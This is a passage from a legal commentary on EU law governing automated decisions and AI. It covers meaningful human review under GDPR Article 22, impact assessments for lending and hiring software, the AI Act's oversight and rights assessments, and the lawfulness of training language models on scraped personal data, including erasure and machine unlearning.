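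The argument also depends on the factual premise that nobody can detect automation bias from a single decision. Lazcoz and de Hert disagree with Guido Noto La Diega, who thought that only a case-by-case assessment could show whether intervention was meaningful. They are more convincing on automation bias, since an officer who agrees with the software about one applicant may simply be right. But Marta's complaint is about one file. If her officer spent 20 seconds on it, his colleagues' good average performance doesn't answer her complaint, and a court would want his log as well as the overall figures.

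Even the overall rate at which officers change results is hard to interpret. If they change 2%, the software may be excellent or the officers may be approving its results without checking them. A high rate could mean that they are correcting errors or adding their own. The bank could learn more by inserting test files with known mistakes, such as another customer's missed payments, and counting how many the officers catch.

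A DPIA is also mostly a self-assessment. The bank designs the review, tests it and judges the result, and it has a strong interest in finding that the review is meaningful. Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge this limitation and describe their approach as trial and error.

### When the review proves useless

If the bank runs such a test and finds that its officers approve whatever the software recommends, Lazcoz and de Hert would have it redesign the process first. In one model, which they take from Binns, the software handles general patterns and the human looks at the circumstances of the individual case. For instance, the officer might read the file and record a view before seeing the score.

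If nothing works, they conclude that the decisions are solely automated, whatever the bank calls them. The bank must then stop making them or qualify for an exception under Article 22(2). This is the most useful part of their argument, because it attaches a legal consequence to a bad test result.

It also puts the bank in an awkward position, because the contract and consent exceptions require human intervention on request. After showing that its reviewers are useless, the bank would have to offer Marta a review. The review can still be worthwhile, because she can tell the reviewer about the disputed phone contract, which neither the software nor the first officer knew about. If reviewers also ignore what applicants tell them, the bank cannot provide the safeguard and should not be using either exception. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million,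 partly because it relied on the contract exception without suitable safeguards for its riders.

Julien Rossi would put more of this into the GDPR itself. In CLSR in 2026 he proposed a fifth paragraph for Article 22, under which:

- the controller must notify the person of an automated decision without delay;
- the decision is valid only if the person has a clear opportunity to object to its automated nature;
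- that opportunity includes prompt review by someone with the competence and authority "to understand and alter the decision";
- the decision has no effect until the review is complete.

The requirement to understand the decision improves on the regulators' wording. Rossi took it from a suggestion the Ada Lovelace Institute made for the British reform. He described the whole change as light because he thought most of it was already implicit in the law.

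That description doesn't fit the suspension. It would greatly help a driver whose account a platform had closed, because she could keep working during the review. It would not help Marta, because suspending the refusal would not get her the loan. And if a bank's software blocked a card that a thief was using, the block would apparently have to wait until a human reviewed it. The draft also sets no end to the suspension if the person never asks for a review. The paragraph needs an exception for urgent cases and a time limit.

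### A DPIA for software that ranks job applicants

Recruitment is a better example than lending of how a DPIA works, because employers often buy the software from another company. Suppose a retail chain receives 12,000 applications for 300 shift manager jobs. A supplier has trained a model on the chain's records of past applicants and their later careers. The model will rank the new applicants, and recruiters will interview the top 600.

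The chain needs a DPIA because the software evaluates people systematically and the ranking largely determines who gets an interview. The recruiters' involvement doesn't remove this requirement. The chain must do the assessment before it uses the software on anyone and take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one.

It then describes the processing and its purpose. The description should cover the data the model uses, where the data come from, who sees the ranking, and what happens to the 11,400 people below the cut-off. The last point matters for Article 22 because, if no recruiter opens those people's files, software alone has rejected them, however carefully recruiters interview the others.

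The assessment then covers necessity and proportionality. The chain has to explain why it needs this model when a few questions about experience and availability might narrow down the applicants enough. It should also justify each kind of data it uses. Work history is easy to justify, but a personality score derived from a video would be much harder.

The chain must then assess the risks to the applicants, as distinct from those to its own business. If it mostly promoted men in the past, the model may learn to score career histories typical of men higher and to mark down breaks for childcare. A single accuracy figure can hide this. For example, 1,000 of the applicants might be suitable, 800 of them men and 200 women. If the model wrongly ranks 80 of these men and 50 of these women below the cut-off, its error rate for suitable applicants is 13% overall, but 10% for men and 25% for women.

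In practice the chain would not know these numbers, because it learns how applicants perform only if it hires them. The supplier may have test results, but only from other employers or an earlier model. An accurate DPIA would record the error rate as unknown and treat that uncertainty as a risk. The chain could reduce the uncertainty by interviewing a random sample of low-ranked applicants without telling the interviewers how the model had ranked them.

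South Wales Police used live facial recognition in public places and carried out an impact assessment under a police data law whose wording is close to Article 35. The High Court accepted the assessment in 2019, but the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that the assessment had not properly addressed the risks to people's rights. The Court of Appeal also held, under equality law, that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential.

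The DPIA then sets out measures to reduce the risks. For the chain, these might be holding the random interviews, calculating separate error rates for men and women, removing career breaks from the data, and giving recruiters enough time to read files. Article 35(9) also requires the chain to seek the views of the people affected or their representatives, but only "where appropriate". A works council or trade union would be the obvious choice, but the chain can probably avoid asking either.

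The chain has to consult the data protection authority only if a high risk would remain after these measures. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six, and it can also prohibit the processing. A controller that concludes that its measures are sufficient does not have to consult the authority, and it need not publish the DPIA or send it to anyone unless the authority asks. Controllers therefore have an incentive to conclude that the remaining risk is moderate.

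The last step is later review, where machine learning fits the law least well. Article 35(11) requires a controller to check, where necessary, that the processing still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. If the supplier retrains the model every quarter, the DPIA may soon describe software that the chain no longer uses. The risk can also change while the model stays the same, for example if a factory closes and hundreds of older workers apply. Because the chain can only discover a change in risk by testing for it, it would do better to set fixed dates for testing and require the supplier to announce each update in advance.

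### What the assessment is supposed to measure

All of this assumes that people know what a "risk" is, a question discussed at length in CLSR. Gellert's *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) concludes that risk in the GDPR is "compliance risk", meaning that the less a controller complies, the worse the consequences for people's rights. Others had wanted to keep compliance and risk strictly separate.

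This account fits a case such as excessive data collection, where the breach creates the danger. It fits the retail chain less well, because the chain could follow every procedural rule and still overlook suitable women. Even if unfair or inaccurate processing is itself a breach, the chain has to measure unfairness before it can know whether it complies. Gellert seems to partly concede this by adding that the definition matters less than the method of assessment.

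The "high risk" threshold is no clearer. In a 2019 CLSR paper, Katerina Demetzou called high risk an unclarified concept and argued that a meaningful DPIA requires a common understanding of it. The regulators offer nine criteria, such as scoring people, using new technology or handling data about vulnerable people, and generally expect a DPIA if two apply. The ranking software easily meets this test. The test is much less helpful at the end of the process, when the chain has to decide whether the remaining risk is high enough to require consultation. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025) still found risk under the GDPR difficult to understand and assess, both in theory and in practice.

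In CLSR in 2018, Alessandro Mantelero argued that impact assessments had focused too narrowly on data quality and security. He proposed a broader model that also covers human rights and social and ethical effects. A questionnaire would guide the controller, and a committee of experts would help with the harder judgements. The retail chain's assessment would then include the effect on a town where the chain is the largest employer, even if no individual applicant could prove a loss.

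Article 35 refers to the "rights and freedoms" of people, so much of the human rights part of the assessment fits within existing law. The social and ethical part is harder to impose. Few people would agree on when a hiring system is bad for a town, and a regulator could hardly fine a company for judging this wrongly. An expert committee would at least include someone other than the project's managers.

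### Oversight and assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act moves part of the work of human oversight to the company that builds the system. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. This last duty offers limited protection, because a tired officer can know about automation bias and still approve the system's result.

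Lazcoz and de Hert worked from the Commission's 2021 draft, which mentioned reviewers' competence, training and authority in a recital but did not oblige the system's user to ensure them. Article 26 of the final Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have all three and to support them. Deployers must also use the provider's instructions when they prepare a DPIA. These instructions must cover the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, information that the retail chain lacked.

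Article 14 does not require a person to review every result. The bank could comply by monitoring the system as a whole, but its decisions could still count as solely automated under the GDPR, so it needs to check both laws.

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in Article 27 is the closest equivalent to a DPIA. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, examines where the duty came from and what a workable template should contain. The two assessments differ in several ways:

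| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any controller whose processing is likely to create a high risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that assess credit or life and health insurance |
| When | Before processing, with a review when the risk changes | Before first use, with an update when the recorded facts change |
| Which rights | Rights and freedoms affected by the use of personal data | All fundamental rights affected by the use of the system |
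| Human review | Covered as one possible safeguard | The deployer must describe its oversight measures |
| Role of the authority | Consultation only if a high risk remains | The deployer normally reports the results |

Marta's bank will therefore need a fundamental rights impact assessment when the postponed high-risk duties apply. The retail chain will not, but a public hospital that bought the same ranking software would. It is hard to see why the protection of an applicant's fundamental rights should depend on who owns the employer, although the chain still has to do a data protection impact assessment.

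If the bank's existing DPIA already meets some of the requirements of Article 27, the FRIA complements it. The description of the system, the groups affected and the oversight measures should carry over with little change. The analysis of rights may not, because a DPIA that deals mainly with security and data retention contains little about discrimination or access to essential services. Mantelero's criticism of DPIA practice suggests that many DPIAs have this gap. For similar systems, the bank can also reuse an earlier FRIA or an assessment by the provider, but the provider will not know the bank's staffing or its officers' workload.

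The range of rights to assess may also cause trouble. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies, and argue that AI can affect others too. A bank that went through each of them would produce a long document, much of it irrelevant to loans. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights mainly for public authorities, divides the assessment into five phases.

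Mantelero prefers a short template and led a project in Catalonia that tested his on real cases. The Polytechnic University of Turin, where he works, says the cases showed that an assessment can focus on the main effects on rights without a long checklist. This is encouraging, but Mantelero was testing his own template. A better test would compare similar systems with and without an assessment and count the harmful features developers removed before anyone used the systems.

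## Personal data in training sets and trained models

Unlike the retail chain's supplier, a company that builds a large language model usually doesn't know whose data it is using, because it copies much of its training text from the open web.

That text also includes information about Marta. In 2016 she became treasurer of an amateur choir, and the choir's website still gives her name, town and mobile number. In 2019 she posted on a public forum, under her own name, about living with epilepsy. In 2025 a developer she had never heard of copied both pages and trained a chatbot's model on them.

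### Collection

The GDPR has no general exception for public information, so the developer became a controller of Marta's data when it copied the pages. Article 14 required it to tell her that it had her data, unless that was impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Developers rely on this exception because they have no contact details for most of the people in their data. In *Generative AI in EU law*, a CLSR article, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) accept that the exception may apply, but call its use for commercial scraping contentious. They want developers to record their reasoning and publish how they collected the data. The exception is harder to rely on in Marta's case, because the developer scraped her phone number and could have used it to contact her.

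In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests ways for developers to collect less data. They could set precise collection criteria, filter out certain kinds of data, and leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping. According to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), a site can show its opposition with a robots.txt file or a CAPTCHA. Comments on the draft closed on 30 October, so the details may change.

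A filter that looks for the pattern of a phone number would catch Marta's mobile number but miss a sentence about her seizures. The volunteer who runs the choir's website probably doesn't know about robots.txt, the file a site uses to ask crawlers not to visit its pages.

### Consent and legitimate interests

A developer who trains a model on personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 GDPR. Consent rarely works for scraped data, because the developer would have to find and ask everyone before copying anything, which Novelli and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. They add that consent must be specific and informed, which is difficult when nobody can predict how the model will be used. People could also withdraw their consent after training, when the developer would find it difficult to act on the withdrawal.

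That leaves Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing if the developer has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and Marta's interests and rights do not override it.

Building a product to sell is enough to meet the first part of the test. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a lawful commercial interest can qualify.

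Necessity means that no less intrusive method would work reasonably well. A language model needs huge amounts of ordinary writing, and forums are a good source of it, but it doesn't need Marta's mobile number. So the developer could meet the necessity test for most of the forum but not for the contact details on the choir's page.

The balancing depends heavily on the facts, including what Marta could reasonably expect, the kind of data, the benefits of the model and the developer's safeguards. In 2019 she expected other patients to read her post, and Novelli and colleagues think people will rarely have expected AI training. They see less harm in a narrow model that only produces a score, since training it reveals nothing new about the people in the data. They are not as lenient about a generative model, which millions of people query and whose output can disclose what it learned.

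The Dutch data protection authority said in 2024 that scraping is almost always illegal. That year Meta stopped plans to train on its European users' posts after the Irish authority raised concerns. But in May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused to block Meta's revised plan, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis for training on adults' public posts. Meta had given its users notice and a form for objecting. The developer in Marta's case offered her neither, so the ruling gives weaker support to its position.

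Marta's forum post raises a further problem because it concerns her health. Article 9 prohibits the processing of special category data, which includes health data, unless one of its own exceptions applies, and none of them is a general balancing test. One exception covers data that the person has manifestly made public. The developer could plausibly rely on this exception for a post that Marta wrote herself on an open forum, but not for a friend's post about her illness.

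Under the EDPB's draft, the prohibition on processing sensitive data might not always apply to developers. In a 2019 case about search engines, the Court of Justice applied the prohibition to the operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a scraper collects incidentally, if the developer takes measures to prevent both their collection and their dissemination. A developer that deliberately scraped an epilepsy forum would have difficulty arguing that it collected the health data incidentally.

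### Reuse and the research exemptions

A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must normally show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The developer collected Marta's post to train a model, so training is its original purpose. If the forum's owner instead sold the developer the archive, the owner would be reusing posts it had collected to run a discussion board. The owner would have to consider the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the posts and the consequences for their authors. Selling patients' posts to an AI company looks hard to defend by those criteria.

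The GDPR relaxes its rules on storage, notice and erasure for scientific research, and presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the data were originally collected. According to guidelines from PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, EU or national law may also limit the rights of access, correction, restriction and objection where these would seriously impair the research. A developer whose work counted as research would gain a great deal, but would still need a legal basis under Article 6.

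In *AI Research and Data Protection* (CLSR, 2021), Meszaros and Ho asked whether the same rules can apply to commercial and academic research. Commercial developers have a decent argument that the GDPR's research exemption covers them, because Recital 159 calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes applied and privately funded work, and no binding article defines the term. Researchers once asked every data protection authority in the EU how it interpreted the exemption, and none had a clear answer.

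Novelli and colleagues would let developers use the research exception for sensitive data to build models for research, but not to exploit them commercially. This test depends on how the model is used. Who funds the work would be a poor test, since a company can publish a new method and a university can build a product. The distinction by use is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because a company may publish a paper about a model one week and sell access to it the next.

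EU member states want to define scientific research in the GDPR. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes their definition as "principle-based", with targeted exemptions for data used in research.

### Whether the trained model contains Marta's data

Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions of the next piece of text. Models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them, even though the finished model has no row for Marta that somebody could look up. This happens most often with text that appears many times in the training data, as *Generative AI and data protection* notes, though it isn't confined to duplicates. If forty local directories had copied the choir's page, the model would be more likely to have learned Marta's number. Other people can extract memorised data through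 suitable queries or infer them from the model's behaviour.

A chatbot that produces a phone number for Marta may have memorised it or made up a plausible one. Someone has to compare the number with the training data to find out which.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. On this view, Marta's rights apply to the training set and to what the chatbot produces, but not to the model. Novelli and colleagues disagree, comparing a model to compressed and encrypted data, with the extraction method as the key.

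Both sides rely on *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice on website visitors' IP addresses. Under the judgment, data is personal if somebody has means of identifying the person that they are reasonably likely to use. Hamburg argues that illegal attacks don't count as such means, and the wording of *Breyer* supports this. Novelli and colleagues answer that it would be wrong to remove the GDPR's protection in exactly the cases where someone attacks the model. There is a practical reason to agree with them, because if the model contains no personal data, the GDPR's duty to secure personal data against attackers doesn't apply to it.

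In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB rejected a general answer to whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody will extract data about people in the training set or that a user will obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The developer must be able to document this, for example with the results of extraction tests.

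The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the breach may affect whether using it is lawful, and a company that deploys somebody else's model should check how the developer built it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the earlier breach doesn't affect whether that operation is lawful. This gives developers a good reason to prevent memorisation, but it could also let a company keep benefiting from data it had no right to use. An authority could still fine the company or, depending on the case, order it to delete the dataset or even the model.

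The Court of Justice ruled on a related question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them, and the dispute went to court.

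The Court held that coded data are personal data only for a holder who can reasonably identify the person. The SRB could, because it kept the key. It therefore had to tell people about the recipients of their data when it collected the data, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

On this reasoning, a hospital that installs a downloaded model to summarise its notes, and has no realistic way to extract Marta's number, may hold no personal data about her. But the comparison with Deloitte is imperfect because Deloitte needed a key that it didn't have, whereas a model that has memorised the choir's page can produce Marta's name and number together. The Court also accepted that data can become personal when a holder makes them available to someone who can identify the person, as the operator of a public chatbot may do.

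### A request for erasure

Marta finds that the chatbot gives out her phone number, and asks the developer to erase it. She can object under Article 21 to processing based on legitimate interests. The developer must then stop using her data, and erase it under Article 17, unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. It is unlikely to have such grounds for keeping a choir treasurer's number.

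Deleting the choir's page from the training set is fairly easy once the developer has found every copy. To stop its software from collecting the page again, the developer may have to put Marta on an exclusion list, which means keeping some of her data. Dealing with a model it has already trained is harder.

CLSR published work on this problem before chatbots were common. In *Humans forget, machines remember*, Fosch-Villaronga, Kieseberg and Li (2018) argued that the law treats human and machine memory alike, although machines do not forget as people do, and concluded that it might be impossible to achieve the aims of the right to be forgotten in AI systems. That now looks too pessimistic for small models, which a developer can simply retrain, but it was a fair warning about large ones.

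Juliussen, Rui and Johansen returned to the question in CLSR in *Algorithms that forget* (2023), which examined machine unlearning, a newer group of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. They pointed out that Article 17 contains little detail on how to erase data, and that it is hard to tell whether a particular person's data affected a model's weights. Marino (2025) cites them for doubts about whether the right to be forgotten is a good reason for developing it, though in their abstract they are fairly hopeful that unlearning could make models more compliant.

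The surest method is full retraining, in which the developer removes Marta's data and trains a new model from scratch. Gogineni (2025), in *Machine Unlearning*, calls this the gold standard, and it would satisfy Article 17 if the developer had found every copy of the data and also withdrew the old model. Retraining a large model for each request is too expensive. The developer could collect requests and apply them all in its next model, but Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", and strangers could have Marta's number for a year while she waits. The developer could also divide the data among several smaller models from the start and retrain only the one that used her data, though that is hard to do with one large language model.

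Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had not been trained on the data. It needs much less computation, but it can damage what the model learned from other data and does not guarantee that the information is gone. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* expresses doubt that such approximations amount to the complete and permanent erasure that some privacy laws envisage. However, the GDPR does not define erasure, and in 2018 Austria's data protection authority accepted that a controller can erase data by anonymising them. By that logic, approximate unlearning could satisfy Article 17 if it made extracting Marta's data as unlikely as Opinion 28/2024 requires.

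Research published in 2025 suggests that common methods often fall short of this. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models after unlearning by storing their weights less precisely, a routine way to run models on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that the models showed rose from 21% before this compression to 83% after it. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by briefly training models on a small amount of loosely related text. In both experiments, unlearning had apparently hidden much of the information without removing it.

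Planning for deletion from the start may work better. Help Net Security's *Machine unlearning gets a practical privacy upgrade* describes a method that first trains a model on anonymised data and then fine-tunes it on the full dataset. When someone asks for deletion, the developer goes back to the first model and fine-tunes it again without that person's data. On most datasets the method matched or beat the alternatives, including full retraining. But the tests used tables and images, and a developer cannot add this first stage to a language model that is already trained.

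Output filtering blocks certain answers without changing the weights. It is quick and may be the most useful thing the developer can do for Marta this week, but it is crude. When the campaign group noyb complained in 2024 about a false date of birth in ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI said it could not block the date without blocking everything else about the person. Under Hamburg's view, only the output would be personal data, so a filter might be enough. If the weights contain Marta's number, filtering doesn't erase it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

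### Sensitive data for detecting bias

The AI Act permits some use of sensitive data to test for bias, which the GDPR makes difficult. A supplier cannot easily check whether its ranking software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing which applicants belong to it. Article 10(5) originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they had corrected the bias.

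The Commission proposed to move this permission to a new Article 4a and extend it to deployers and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The proposal relaxed the test of strict necessity for these added cases, and the EU's data protection regulators asked lawmakers to keep the test. The proposal was part of the bill that postponed the high-risk duties. The Council gave the bill final approval (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect in July.

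The permission covers only correcting bias, so it does not allow the developer to use Marta's forum post to train its chatbot for other purposes. Even to test whether the chatbot treats people with epilepsy worse, the developer probably would not need her post, because it could use invented ones. Novelli and colleagues want a separate exception for training, with similarly strong safeguards, to allow socially beneficial models in areas such as medicine. The member states' position on the Digital Omnibus includes an exception for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI. According to The Brussels Times, they added safeguards to the Commission's version.

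### The proposed rule on AI training

The same package would mention AI training in the GDPR for the first time. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the member states' Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). Many developers already do this, but its legality is disputed, and the new article would settle the dispute in their favour.

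noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text a "digital expropriation" and says that it would make processing in the context of AI automatically lawful. That probably goes too far. If the article relies on Article 6(1)(f), a court can still ask whether the developer needed Marta's phone number and whether her interests outweigh its own. The pressure on that balancing would be real, though, since a developer could argue that lawmakers had already approved its purpose.

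noyb is more persuasive about the safeguards. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object. According to noyb, the member states refer instead to the ordinary right in Article 21, which Marta has anyway and which a company can defeat with compelling grounds. An unconditional right would be more valuable to her, but she could use it only if she knew that the developer had her data.

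The Commission also wanted to write the holder-based approach of *EDPS v SRB* into the definition of personal data. The member states refused to change the definition but would clarify when a person is identifiable and what pseudonymisation means. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the new rules on pseudonymisation are meant to make AI training easier, with technical and legal advice from the EDPB. The refusal to change the definition may matter less than it appears, because the Court's judgment applies to the existing one anyway.

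None of this is law yet. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in early October, in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, that the groups in the European Parliament were still far from agreement.

The EDPB and the Commission announced in 2025 that they were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, expects further changes to both laws. Guidance on training would have to cover a legal basis and an exception for sensitive data that the legislature may rewrite in 2027.
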